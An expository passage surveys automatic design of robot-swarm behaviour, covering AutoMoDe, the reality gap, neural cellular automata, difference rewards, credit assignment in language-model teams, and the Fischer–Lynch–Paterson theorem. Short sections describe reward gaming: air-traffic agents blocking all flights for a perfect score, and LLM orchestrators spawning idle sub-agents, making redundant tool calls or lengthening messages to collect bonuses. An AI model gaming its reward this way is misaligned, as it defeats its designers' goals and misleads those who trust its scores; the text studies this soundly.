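AutoMoDe, which a group at the Université libre de Bruxelles introduced in 2014, designs programs for the e-puck, a wheeled robot 7 cm across. An e-puck can detect light, obstacles a few centimeters away, and whether the floor beneath it is black, gray or white. It can also measure the distance and direction to other e-pucks within 70 cm.

AutoMoDe builds every program from twelve ready-made modules. Six are behaviors: explore, stop, move toward or away from light, and move toward or away from neighbors. The other six are conditions for changing behavior: black floor, gray floor, white floor, many neighbors, few neighbors, and a random event with a fixed probability. Each program is a finite state machine, in which each state is a behavior and each arrow between states is a condition. It has up to four states, with up to four arrows leaving each.

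*AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two states. A robot moves toward its neighbors until the floor is black, and then stops. In each 100-millisecond step after that, it starts moving again with probability 0.25, or with certainty if the floor has turned gray. On a black patch, the robot therefore rests for four steps on average, moves for one, and rests again.

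The designer supplies a score. When the robots have to gather in a shelter, for example, the score is

$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} N(t).$$

The run lasts $T$ time steps, and $N(t)$ counts the robots inside at step $t$. The first version of AutoMoDe, called Vanilla, draws a large set of random state machines and runs a race between them. Each round runs all remaining candidates on the same new simulated test and eliminates any that is significantly worse than another. Poor candidates use few simulations, which leaves more for comparing the good ones.

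### Automatic design against human designers

Francesca and colleagues compared AutoMoDe with human designers by recruiting five doctoral students with about two years' experience in swarm robotics. Each student invented a task without knowing which design methods the study would compare. One task was to form a connected network covering as much of the arena as possible, and another was to spread out while avoiding black patches. Each student then programmed two of the other students' tasks, one in unrestricted C++ and one using only AutoMoDe's modules. They had four hours per task and could watch simulations but not test their programs on real robots.

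The automatic methods had 200,000 simulated runs per task. At two minutes each, those runs would take about nine months in real time, but a computer cluster finished them in 2 hours and 20 minutes. Besides Vanilla, the comparison included EvoStick, which evolves a neural network that converts 24 sensor readings directly into two wheel speeds. EvoStick starts with 100 random networks. In each generation, it keeps the best 20 and replaces the other 80 with randomly altered copies of those 20.

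Every program then ran ten times on 20 real robots. Over the five tasks, the programs that the students had to build from the modules did best. Vanilla came next, ahead of both EvoStick and the students' unrestricted programs. The students had expected their unrestricted programs to do better than the ones built from modules.

The students had beaten Vanilla using its own modules, so the researchers concluded that its search was the weak part. They replaced it with a series of races, each starting from new candidates similar to the survivors of the last. The improved version, Chocolate, beat both Vanilla and the students in a second round of real-robot tests. But each task had only one human program of each kind, so the result could depend heavily on how well a student suited a task. The researchers had also chosen the new search method after seeing results on the same five tasks.

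### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between a simulator and the world where the robots will work. In the comparison with the students, it hurt the evolved networks most. One task required robots to cover a white square and the edge of a black circle. In four of ten runs with real robots using an evolved network, at least one of the two places ended up with no robots.

A more advanced way of evolving networks does not solve the problem. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested nine methods on five missions, again with 20 e-pucks. In simulation, all nine clearly beat a control program that made the robots wander at random, and some did better than Chocolate on some missions. On real robots, the networks were barely better than random wandering. Chocolate's performance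 also fell, but much less.

All the methods used the same simulator, so its inaccuracy alone cannot explain why some lost more performance than others. The random walk, which nobody had optimized, performed about as well in reality as in simulation. Hasselmann and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, in which a search tunes a program to details of the simulator that do not hold outside it. Simulated robots slipped past one another and along the walls, but real ones got stuck and formed clusters. Slight differences between the real robots' sensors and motors also disrupted the orderly circling seen in simulation.

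A neural network with freely adjustable weights can represent far more ways to move than twelve modules and at most four states allow, including many that work only because of such details. The students' programs fit this explanation, since those built from modules lost less performance in the move to real robots than those written freely. Francesca (2017) also tuned neural networks with Vanilla's search method. These networks did no better than evolved ones, so the search method was not the source of AutoMoDe's advantage.

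However, these experiments do not separate the effect of the number of possible programs from the effect of the modules' quality. People wrote the modules for this robot, and every module that moves it includes obstacle avoidance, which would help near walls regardless of how many programs were possible.

A narrow space also excludes some good programs. E-pucks can send messages, but none of the twelve modules uses this ability, so Chocolate could not find a solution that depends on communication. EvoStick did better than Vanilla on the task of forming a large network, even on real robots.

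In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to choose the parameters of a physical model, within fixed limits, instead of setting the robot's speed directly. These parameters control how strongly goals and obstacles attract or repel the robot, how strongly robots spread out from crowded places, and how readily they switch between phases of a mission. The team tested this on foraging, navigation in formation, and search and rescue, mostly in simulation, and checked the main behaviors on real e-pucks.

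### Training cells to grow a picture

Neural cellular automata usually run only on a computer, so their designers can search a much larger space of rules without accounting for physical constraints such as walls and motors. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) trained a single rule, shared by every cell in a grid, to grow a picture from one starting cell.

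Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, use the standard version of the method. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Four give its color and opacity, and the other twelve are hidden values that do not appear in the picture but can guide its growth. Apart from a step that clears cells with no visible neighbors, the rule is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + M \cdot f_\theta(\text{the cell and its eight neighbors}),$$

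where $x$ is the cell's 16 numbers and $f_\theta$ is a small neural network with about 8,000 adjustable parameters $\theta$. The factor $M$ is 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, so about half of the cells update in each step and no shared clock is necessary.

In training, the computer runs the rule for 64 to 96 steps and measures how far the result is from the target picture. Because the cells hold continuous values rather than "on" or "off", the computer can work backward through the steps and calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly and starts again. Zuo and colleagues repeat this 8,000 times. After training, the parameters encode the picture, and every cell uses the same parameters, much as every Kilobot stores the same image.

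Nothing in this training makes a rule preserve the picture after step 96. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that some pictures then exploded and others decayed, though a few were almost stable. To make the pictures persist, they started most training runs from pictures that the rule had produced earlier, so the training penalized any drift away from the finished picture. To make the rule regenerate damaged parts, they also damaged some of those starting pictures.

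Zuo and colleagues trained ten rules with each of the three methods, using a flower and a heart as targets. All thirty rules reproduced their target pictures accurately at step 96, but they behaved very differently after that.

| Starting states in training | Still on target at step 4,096 | Error caused by damage, 80 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| One cell | 2 of 10 | 46% larger for both pictures |
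| Earlier pictures as well | 10 of 10 | 7% larger (flower), 4% smaller (heart) |
| Damaged pictures as well | 10 of 10 | 85% smaller (flower), 99% smaller (heart) |

All thirty rules were trained with random updates, but only those also trained on damage repaired it well. Random updates alone were therefore not enough for good self-repair, which the computer scientist Sebastian Risi attributes partly to unpredictability, such as cells updating at random times, in Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of 'Game of Life'* (2025). Random timing mainly helped the training succeed. All ten persistent rules trained with random updates learned the picture, compared with three of the ten trained with all cells updating together. The ten trained with random updates then kept the picture for 4,096 steps even when all cells updated together. Random timing is not essential for training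 either, because slower training with all cells updating together succeeded in the four cases the researchers tried.

Random timing seems to matter more for some other tasks. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) applies the method to mazes and Sudoku. It reports that random timing during training was critical, especially for Sudoku, for solving kinds of puzzle that had not appeared in training. Noise, damage and changes of target were also critical. In one experiment, cells updated less often when their current values pointed clearly to an answer, which roughly halved the time needed to repair a damaged maze and solve it.

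Researchers have also begun to apply these automata to robots. Quanta Magazine describes a simulated string of beads, trained to swim like a tadpole, in which each bead responds only to its neighbors. In Sakana AI's *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata*, several automata compete for space and keep learning as they run, so there is no finished rule to test before release.

### What a score leaves open

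The ten rules trained from one cell had excellent scores, but eight of them later lost the picture. The scores covered only steps 64 to 96.

Scores for robots can also omit differences between behaviors, which the designer has to add if they matter. In one of Hasselmann and colleagues' missions, robots must pass through a gate from north to south, and the score is the number of correct crossings minus the number of wrong ones. A swarm with 10 correct crossings and no wrong ones scores the same as one with 30 correct and 20 wrong. In another mission, the score is the number of robots on a black area after exactly 120 seconds, so robots that arrived early and settled there count the same as robots that are only crossing it then.

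A search can also find rules that meet a requirement in a way the designer did not intend. Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine about training animal patterns to withstand damage to their eyes. The training failed to make the eyes stable enough, and the patterns began growing extra ones, so an animal might have three. The extra eyes offer some protection against losing one, but the example is informal, and Mordvintsev gave no figures for how much they helped.

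### From a verbal instruction to code

Language models offer a way to avoid writing a score by hand. *GenSwarm* (2025) describes a system that turns an instruction in ordinary language into control code for a group of robots. Several language-model agents divide up the work of identifying the constraints in the instruction, designing a policy, writing the code, running it in simulation and then on real robots, and revising it in response to feedback. The user does not need to supply worked examples.

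An engineer can read the resulting code, which is an advantage over a network's weights. But an instruction such as "surround the target" doesn't specify how close the robots should come or what they should do if one breaks down. The language model has to fill in those details, and the user may not notice a wrong guess until the robots act on it. The reality gap also remains, since the system tests its code in simulation first.

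### Optimizing a rule without losing its proof

In *Optimization of Swarm Behavior Assisted by an Automatic Local Proof*, Coppola and de Croon (2018) start with a rule that provably forms the desired pattern and use search only to make the pattern form faster.

Their simulated agents live on a square grid. They have no memory, send no messages, and see only which of the eight surrounding squares are occupied, although they all know which way is north. An agent can therefore have $2^8 = 256$ views. The designer lists the views that occur in the finished pattern, and an agent with one of those views stays where it is. Any other agent may make a random move if the move cannot cause a collision or split the group. As with the local check schemes of Yamins and Nagpal, a computer must first verify that no wrong pattern consists entirely of listed views.

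Further conditions ensure that the group can always keep rearranging itself and never gets trapped. If all the conditions hold, the agents eventually form the pattern from any connected starting arrangement. The conditions concern only what one agent can see and do, so checking them takes no longer for a large swarm than for a small one. But forming the pattern can take a long time, and even simple patterns with a few agents took hundreds of moves.

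Coppola and de Croon speed up the rule in three stages:

1. They make agents stay still in more situations, as long as this creates no new pattern in which everyone is stuck. For a triangle of four agents, the number of permitted combinations of view and move falls from 543 to 172.
2. A genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters candidate rules, removes more of these combinations. It rejects any change that violates the conditions of the proof.
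3. A second genetic algorithm adjusts the probability of each remaining move. The score is the average number of moves the simulated group needs to finish.

The proof depends on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are, so in the third stage the search can make a move very rare but may not reduce its probability to zero. A poor score can make the resulting rule slow, but it can't make the rule settle into the wrong pattern.

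For the four-agent triangle and the hexagon, the final rules were faster than the originals, in some cases by orders of magnitude, and the group formed the pattern in every test. The third stage failed for a triangle of nine agents. The early candidates took too long to simulate, and the number of moves varied so much between runs that ten runs gave a poor estimate of the average. Coppola and de Croon suspect that part of the difficulty is fundamental, because each agent in a larger swarm sees a smaller share of the group and so has less information for choosing a helpful move. The nine agents still had a slow rule that would provably form their triangle.

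## Giving each agent a reward instead of a rule

Automatic search scores the whole group and installs the winning program in every member. A designer can instead let each agent learn from its own reward. The agent tries different actions and repeats those that bring high rewards, and the designer chooses only the rewards. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, state the inverse problem in terms of rewards. Given an objective $G$ that scores the whole group's behavior, which individual rewards will produce a high $G$ when each agent pursues its own? Legislators face a version of this problem when they write antitrust law, but they have to work with what people already want, whereas an engineer can choose everything that an artificial agent pursues.

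### Equal shares, team reward and difference reward

Suppose two agents each choose one of two sites to observe, worth 10 and 4. A site counts once however many agents cover it, so $G$ is 14 if they separate and 10 if both choose the better site. The designer could use any of these rewards:

- Equal shares: the agents at a site divide its value equally.
- Team reward: every agent receives $G$.
- Difference reward: every agent receives $G$ minus what $G$ would be without that agent.

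In symbols, the difference reward of agent $i$ is

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(\varnothing, a_{-i}),$$

where $a_i$ is the agent's own action, $a_{-i}$ is what all the others do, and $\varnothing$ means that agent $i$ is absent. If both agents start at the site worth 10, each compares staying with moving:

| Reward | If it stays | If it moves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5 | 4 | Both stay, $G = 10$ |
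| Team reward | 10 | 14 | One moves, $G = 14$ |
| Difference reward | 10 − 10 = 0 | 14 − 10 = 4 | One moves, $G = 14$ |

With equal shares, an agent that moves to the poorer site loses 1, although the group gains 4. Starting the agents at different sites does not help, because the one at the poorer site can raise its reward from 4 to 5 by joining the other.

The difference reward avoids this because its second term does not depend on what agent $i$ does. If the agent switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ while the others stay put, that term cancels:

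$$D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

The agent's reward therefore rises or falls by exactly as much as $G$. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* points out that a reward stays aligned with $G$ whatever term the designer subtracts, as long as that term does not depend on the agent's own move. With the team reward, the designer subtracts nothing.

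A game is a potential game if one function, the potential, changes by the same amount as a player's reward whenever that player alone switches actions. *Communication-Free Distributed Coverage for Networked Systems* (2015) notes that designers of cooperative systems usually choose rewards that make the group objective $G$ the potential. Marden, Arslan and Shamma set out this approach in *Cooperative Control and Potential Games* (2009). If agents switch one at a time, and only when their own reward rises, then $G$ rises with every switch. Because there are finitely many arrangements, the switching must end, and it ends at a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which no agent can increase its reward by switching alone.

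Taking turns matters because if both agents at the better site respond to their difference rewards at the same moment, they both move to the poorer site, then both move back, and so on forever.

### A bar with 168 customers

With two agents, the team reward does as well as the difference reward. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) compared all three rewards in a simulation of 168 agents. Every week each agent picked one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with $x$ visitors was worth $x e^{-x/6}$, which is highest at six visitors, and $G$ was the sum over the week. Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for each night, updated it after every visit, and chose nights with higher estimates more often.

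There are far too many agents for the bar, so the best they can do is put six on each of six nights and crowd the other 132 into the seventh. After 2,000 weeks, agents with difference rewards had found this arrangement.

| Reward | Average weekly $G$ |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3.25 |
| Team reward | 6.01 |
| Difference reward | 13.05 |

The formula explains why equal shares did so badly. An agent's share of a night is $e^{-x/6}$, which is larger on an emptier night, so the agents spread out evenly. Each night then has 24 visitors and is worth only 0.44. If the agents instead start in the best arrangement, an agent on the crowded night has a share of almost nothing and would move to a night with six visitors to get 0.31. Under the difference reward it stays where it is, because moving would lower $G$ by about 0.03 and so earn it a negative reward.

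Equal shares always add up to $G$, so any change that raises every agent's share also raises $G$. Wolpert and colleagues show that this is the wrong property to require, because agents switch individually, and a switch that raises one agent's share can lower the others' combined share by more.

The team reward eventually led to the best arrangement, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. An agent that makes a good choice may still see $G$ fall because of what the other 167 did that week. Subtracting the value $G$ would have without the agent removes most of that noise. The difference reward also requires less information, since it depends only on attendance on the night the agent chose, while the team reward depends on attendance on all seven nights.

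### Where agents get stuck

A difference reward is aligned with $G$ when one agent switches at a time. Suppose agent 1 can reach sites worth 10 and 9, and agent 2 can reach the same site worth 10 and another worth 1. If agent 1 takes the 10 and agent 2 takes the 1, $G$ is 11. Agent 1 would lose 1 by moving to the 9, and agent 2 would get nothing for moving to the 10, which agent 1 already covers. Neither moves, although $G$ would be 19 if they both did. They wouldn't move under the team reward either, because it ranks each agent's options in the same order as the difference reward does.

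Equal shares would have worked for this pair. Agent 2 would join agent 1 for a share of 5, and agent 1 would then leave for the site worth 9. The difference reward fails here, although it succeeded in the example with sites worth 10 and 4, where equal shares failed.

The price of anarchy measures how bad such outcomes can get. It is the value of $G$ at the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible value, here 11/19 or about 58%. (Some authors turn the ratio upside down.) Adrian Vetta proved that it is never below one half in what are known as valid utility games. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) lists the three conditions that define them:

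1. $G$ is submodular, which means that an agent adds at least as much to a smaller group as to a larger one that contains it.
2. Each agent's reward is at least what the agent adds to $G$.
3. The rewards add up to no more than $G$.

*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) states the bound for a $G$ that is also never negative and never falls when agents cover more. Coverage problems meet all these conditions, whether agents receive difference rewards or equal shares.

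For difference rewards in a coverage problem, the proof starts with the sites that the best arrangement covers and an equilibrium misses. For each of these sites, some agent could cover it by switching to its part in the best arrangement. At equilibrium no agent gains by switching, so each agent's current reward is at least the total value of the missed sites it would pick up. Summing over all agents, the missed sites are worth no more than the sum of the current rewards, which is at most $G$. The best arrangement is therefore worth at most twice as much as the equilibrium.

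The bound cannot be improved for this reward. If agent 1's second site is worth 10 instead of 9, and agent 2's second site is worth nothing, the agents can get stuck at a total value of 10 when 20 is possible.

Submodularity is essential. Suppose two agents can lift a beam together, worth 100, or do separate small jobs worth 1 each. If both are doing small jobs, $G$ is 2, and an agent that switches to the beam alone lowers it to 1. Neither agent switches, so $G$ stays at 2% of its maximum.

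Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems*, ask whether a different reward could guarantee more than half. They consider all rules that reward each agent with a fraction of its site's value that depends only on how many agents are there. If the best arrangement must always be an equilibrium, as it is with difference rewards, no such rule can guarantee more than half. Without that requirement, a known rule guarantees $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, and no fast centralized algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. But in some problems even the best equilibrium under this rule reaches only 63%. Ramaswamy and colleagues show that if agents also knew the value of the most valuable uncovered site anywhere in the system, the best arrangement could be an equilibrium without losing the 63% guarantee.

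All these guarantees apply to equilibria, and *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) notes that an equilibrium is hard to compute in general. The guarantees also assume that agents can see who else is at a site. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026) finds that a single communication failure lowers the best possible guarantee for coverage to below half. If additional agents at a site still add enough value, the guarantee stays above half even when no agent can see any other.

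### Finding out what G would be without an agent

In the bar problem, an agent can calculate its difference reward from one attendance figure. In most applications, someone has to work out what would have happened without the agent, which may mean rerunning a simulation for every agent.

Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, measured this extra computation using FACET, a NASA simulator of US air traffic. Each agent controlled one point on the map and set how far apart aircraft had to be when they passed it. Larger gaps relieve congestion downstream but cause delays. $G$ penalized both congestion and delays, so values closer to zero are better. With 20 agents, calculating every difference reward exactly takes 21 simulator runs per learning step, compared with one for the team reward.

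The researchers therefore also tested an estimate. $G$ is a known formula applied to the number of aircraft in each sector at each time, and only those counts need the simulator. Each agent records the average counts that followed each of its settings, and the average counts over all settings. The difference between the average for its current setting and the overall average indicates how that setting affected the traffic. The agent subtracts that difference from the actual counts and applies the formula again.

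| Reward | Simulator runs | $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Difference reward, exact | 2,100 | −277.0 |
| Difference reward, estimated | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Difference reward, exact | 44,100 | −219.9 |

With the same number of runs, the estimate beat the exact calculation because it allowed 2,100 learning steps instead of 100. With 21 times as many runs, the exact reward did only slightly better than the estimate. The estimates were poor early in training, when agents using them did no better than agents with the team reward. The estimates also rely on each aircraft being affected mostly by one agent, so that the agents' effects on the counts roughly add up.

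The designer also has to decide what "without the agent" means. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer returned to the bar with 60 agents that attended between one and six nights a week. They tested three rewards, which compared $G$ with what it would have been if the agent had stayed at home, come every night, or spread its visits evenly over the week. All three are aligned with $G$, but some are easier to learn from than others. The evenly-spread reward worked well however many nights agents attended. The stay-at-home reward did slightly worse when they attended many nights, and the every-night reward did poorly when they attended few. However, the stay-at-home reward requires attendance figures only for the nights the agent attended, while the other two require more.

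### Credit in teams of language models

The credit-assignment problem is working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. It arises again with teams of language models, which often receive a single score after a long series of messages. Zhang's survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes two problems with giving every agent that score. An agent that contributes almost nothing receives the same credit as the rest, and the signal about any one decision weakens as the number of decisions grows. Most of the academic methods in the survey were trained on runs of up to about 100 decisions, while Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, reports up to 4,000 steps by 300 sub-agents.

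Moonshot avoided part of the problem by training only the orchestrator and keeping the sub-agents fixed. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives "credit assignment ambiguity" and unstable training as the reasons. Because the sub-agents are fixed, they do not learn to work as a team.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the difference reward almost directly. One model, the Thinker, writes out reasoning that another, the Solver, uses to answer a mathematics problem. The Solver also answers without the reasoning, and the Thinker's reward is the team's result minus this solo result. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets no reward. The researchers could not score the Solver the same way, because without it there is no answer. Its reward instead combines the team's result with its own solo result.

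Accuracy on a set of 500 problems was 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher than with a shared reward for all four base models in the main experiment. Results elsewhere were mixed, and on one smaller test the accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters fell from 57.5% to 45.0%. The method also used extra checks of the Solver's solo answers, so some of the gain may come from additional computation. Li and colleagues prove that the subtraction does not bias learning as long as the solo answer is independent of the Thinker's text. The subtraction reduces noise only if the solo result predicts the pair's score well enough.

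Another drawback of deleting an agent is that its teammates then face a situation that never occurs in normal work. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, replace a message instead of removing it. They return the team to the point just before the message, have the same agent write alternatives, and let the rest of the team finish from each one. A message earns credit if it leads to better results than the alternatives. Agents that communicate only through recorded text can go back to an earlier point this way, but a robot team rarely could. With two agents based on a 4-billion-parameter model, this training reached 82.8% on the same 500-problem test. Training with a single shared score reached 74.5%, and using a trained model to predict the value of each decision reached 69.3%. All three methods used eight runs per problem.

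The advantage may not carry over to long chains. Chen and colleagues split the re-runs of each team's opening message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. With the same number of re-runs per decision, the correlation between the halves was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. Noise roughly doubled between two agents and ten, but the larger change was that the opening message hardly affected the ten-agent chain's final answer, so there were almost no differences to rank. Re-running also loses its guarantee when agents act on something the text cannot restore, such as an outside system that has since changed.

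### When G itself is wrong

The equality between a change in $D_i$ and a change in $G$ holds for any $G$, including one that omits something the designer cares about. In that case, better credit assignment only helps the agents pursue the wrong objective more effectively.

When Tumer and Agogino set the weight on delay to zero for their air traffic agents, so that $G$ counted only congestion, the agents required such large gaps between aircraft that they blocked all traffic. This earned a perfect score because there was no congestion. Agents with every type of reward found this solution, and so did a random search.

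Language-model teams offer more opportunities for this kind of error, because designers often add further terms to the final score. Moonshot's reward for its orchestrator, as Zhang reports it, is

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}.$$

The three terms reward success at the task, parallel work, and sub-agents that finish their work. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. A bonus for parallel work is useful at first, since an orchestrator that never creates sub-agents cannot learn how to use them. But if the bonus is crude, the orchestrator can collect it by creating sub-agents that do nothing useful. Similarly, agents rewarded for successful tool calls make redundant calls, and agents rewarded for their messages write longer ones.

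The number of agents running at once is a poor measure of time saved. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of language models as orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents in parallel but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash ran a moderate number and saved the most time.

The $r_{\text{finish}}$ term discourages idle sub-agents. Moonshot reduces both weights to zero during training, so that by the end only success at the task is rewarded. Zhang found no published method for deciding when to reduce such weights or by how much, and people had set the weights by hand in every system in the survey that combined several rewards.

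## Agreement when one member may stop: the Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem

A row of agents with enough memory can form the half-and-half pattern. But consensus, in which all working agents must settle on one value, can be impossible even for agents with unlimited memory that can message everyone. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic rules can guarantee consensus if messages may take any finite time and one agent may crash.

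Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's main example was a database spread over several computers. The computers that handle parts of a transaction must either all record it or all discard it. If one bank computer records its half of a transfer and another discards the other half, money appears or vanishes.

### What the theorem assumes

Each agent starts with a 0 or a 1 and has to decide on a 0 or a 1. In a population protocol, agents may change their answers as often as they like, but here a decision is final. Aspnes (2018), in *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, gives the three usual requirements:

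- Agreement: all agents that decide choose the same value.
- Validity: the chosen value is one that some agent started with.
- Termination: every agent that does not crash eventually decides.

The first two are safety properties and the third is a liveness property. Fischer and colleagues required only that some agent eventually decides and that both 0 and 1 are possible decisions, which excludes agents that always choose 0. Because this task is easier, proving it impossible also proves the usual one impossible.

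The theorem makes these assumptions about the agents and the network:

- The agents are deterministic, so an agent's state and the message it receives fix what it does next.
- Every message arrives intact and exactly once, but after any finite delay and in any order.
- The agents have no synchronized clocks, so they cannot use time-outs.
- No agent can tell whether another has crashed or is only slow.
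- At most one agent crashes, and it may do so at any moment.

Real networks also lose and duplicate messages, and more than one computer can fail. Leaving those problems out makes the proof stronger, because it shows that consensus is impossible even without them.

### Three agents, one of them silent

Suppose three agents vote and the majority wins. Agent A starts with 1, agent B starts with 0, and nobody has heard from agent C.

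If A and B wait for C's vote and C has crashed, they wait forever.

If they decide without C, they need a rule for ties. Suppose a tie counts as 0, so A and B both decide 0. But C was only slow, and it started with 1. If A's vote reaches C before B's does, C has two votes for 1 and decides 1. The agents now disagree, although none of them crashed. If a tie counts as 1 instead, the same disagreement occurs when C starts with 0 and hears from B first.

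C could ask the others what they decided before making its own decision, but they may have crashed, so C would again have to choose between waiting for a reply and guessing. The theorem shows that no exchange of messages can eliminate this choice.

### A start that leaves the outcome open

The proof tracks the system's configuration, which consists of every agent's internal state and all the messages in transit. An event is a single step in which one agent receives a message or finds none, updates its state and sends any messages its rules require. Because the agents are deterministic, the starting configuration and the sequence of events determine every later configuration.

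A configuration is open ("bivalent" in the paper) if the agents could still decide on either 0 or 1, depending on which events come next. Any other configuration is committed to 0 or to 1, even if no agent can tell yet.

Now assume that some protocol (the rules for all the agents together) always leads to a decision, and never to two different ones, even if one agent crashes. The first step is to show that this protocol has an open starting configuration.

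Suppose it had none. Both decisions are possible, so some starts would be committed to 0 and others to 1. Changing one agent's starting value at a time leads from any start to any other. With three agents, one such chain is

$$000 \to 001 \to 011 \to 111.$$

Suppose every start were committed to either 0 or 1. In a chain of starts that leads from one committed to 0 to one committed to 1, changing one agent's value at a time, the outcome must switch between two neighbors. Say these are 001, committed to 0, and 011, committed to 1. They differ only in the second agent's value. If that agent crashes before it sends anything, the other two still have to decide, and they are in the same position in both cases. The same events would lead them to the same decision, so the two starts cannot be committed to different values. At least one start is therefore open.

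### Delivering any message while the outcome stays open

The second step is a lemma about pending events. If the system is in an open configuration and an event $e$ could happen next, such as the delivery of a particular message to agent $p$, then the system can go through zero or more other events, then $e$, and still be open.

Suppose instead that $e$ always commits the system, however long it is delayed. The outcome is open, so $e$ must commit the system to 0 if it happens at some points and to 1 if it happens at others. All these points are reachable from the original configuration one event at a time, without $e$. Somewhere among them there must be two neighboring configurations, $X$ and $Y$, with these properties:

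- A single event $e'$ leads from $X$ to $Y$.
- If $e$ happens at $X$, it commits the system to one value, say 0.
- If $e$ happens at $Y$, it commits the system to the other value, 1.

If $e$ and $e'$ happen at different agents, neither step affects the other, so $e$ followed by $e'$ leads from $X$ to the same configuration as $e'$ followed by $e$. But the first order commits the system to 0 and the second commits it to 1, which is a contradiction.

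If both events happen at $p$, their order may matter. But $p$ might crash at $X$, so the other agents must be able to decide without it. Suppose they do, and $p$ turns out to have been only slow. If $p$ then performs $e$, the system reaches a configuration it could also have reached if $p$ had performed $e$ at $X$, before the others acted, so the outcome must be 0. If $p$ instead performs $e'$ and then $e$, the outcome must be 1 for the same reason. The other agents' decision is already final and cannot match both outcomes.

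Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the lemma holds.

### The endless run

The last part of the proof applies the lemma repeatedly. We begin at an open start and put the agents in a queue. We take the agent at the front and its oldest undelivered message, or an empty step if it has none. By the lemma, the system can reach another open configuration in which that delivery or empty step is the most recent event. We then move the agent to the back of the queue and continue with the next one, forever.

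Every agent keeps getting turns and every message arrives, so the run obeys all the rules of the network. But no agent ever decides, because a decision would settle the outcome, which stays open throughout the run. This contradicts the assumption that the protocol always leads to a decision.

No agent crashes in this run, but the proof relies on the possibility of a crash. Otherwise, the agents could wait for every vote.

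### What the theorem leaves possible

Under the theorem, a protocol can still guarantee that no two agents decide differently in any run, as long as some runs may continue forever without a decision.

The theorem also does not imply that an endless run is likely. Such a run requires each message to arrive at just the moment that keeps the outcome open. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* points out that a designer can make the chance of such a run as small as desired. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result does not rule out practical solutions. They took it as a reason to describe real timing more accurately, or to require less than certain termination. They also warned that every protocol for committing a transaction has a "window of vulnerability", a period in which the delay of one computer can hold up all the others indefinitely.

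The timing of a crash matters too. The same paper gives a protocol that always succeeds if any crashes happen before the start and a majority of the agents are alive. With five agents, it works as follows:

1. Each agent announces itself and waits to hear from two others.
2. It tells everyone its starting value and which two agents it heard from.
3. It waits for the same report from every agent it has heard of, including those it knows only from other reports.

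Waiting is safe here because any agent that announced itself was alive at the start and will stay alive. Every agent uses the reports to identify the only group of three or more agents that all heard from one another, directly or through others, and from nobody outside the group. Every agent then applies the same rule to the values of the group's members.

However, a shared clock is not enough for consensus if the network loses messages. Gafni and Losa (2023), in *Time Is Not a Healer, but It Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20*, discuss a related theorem from the 1980s, which shows that consensus is also impossible when agents act in synchronous rounds but one agent's messages may go missing in each round.

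Any way around the theorem has to change one of its assumptions. Aspnes lists random choices, limits on timing, failure detectors and stronger forms of shared memory. Stronger shared memory can be as simple as one cell that holds "empty", 0 or 1, and that every agent can read and change in one indivisible step. The first agent to find the cell empty writes its own value there, and every later agent adopts that value, so the agents agree as long as the cell itself never fails.

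### Tossing coins

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, let the agents toss coins. The protocol needs a majority of the $N$ agents to keep working, so the number of crashes, $f$, must be below $N/2$. In each round, an agent does the following:

1. It sends its current value to everyone and waits for $N-f$ votes, counting its own.
2. If more than $N/2$ of those votes are for the same value, it proposes that value to everyone. Otherwise it sends a blank.
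3. It waits for $N-f$ of these second messages. If more than $f$ of them propose a value, it decides on that value. If at least one does, it adopts that value for the next round. If all are blank, it tosses a coin for its next value.

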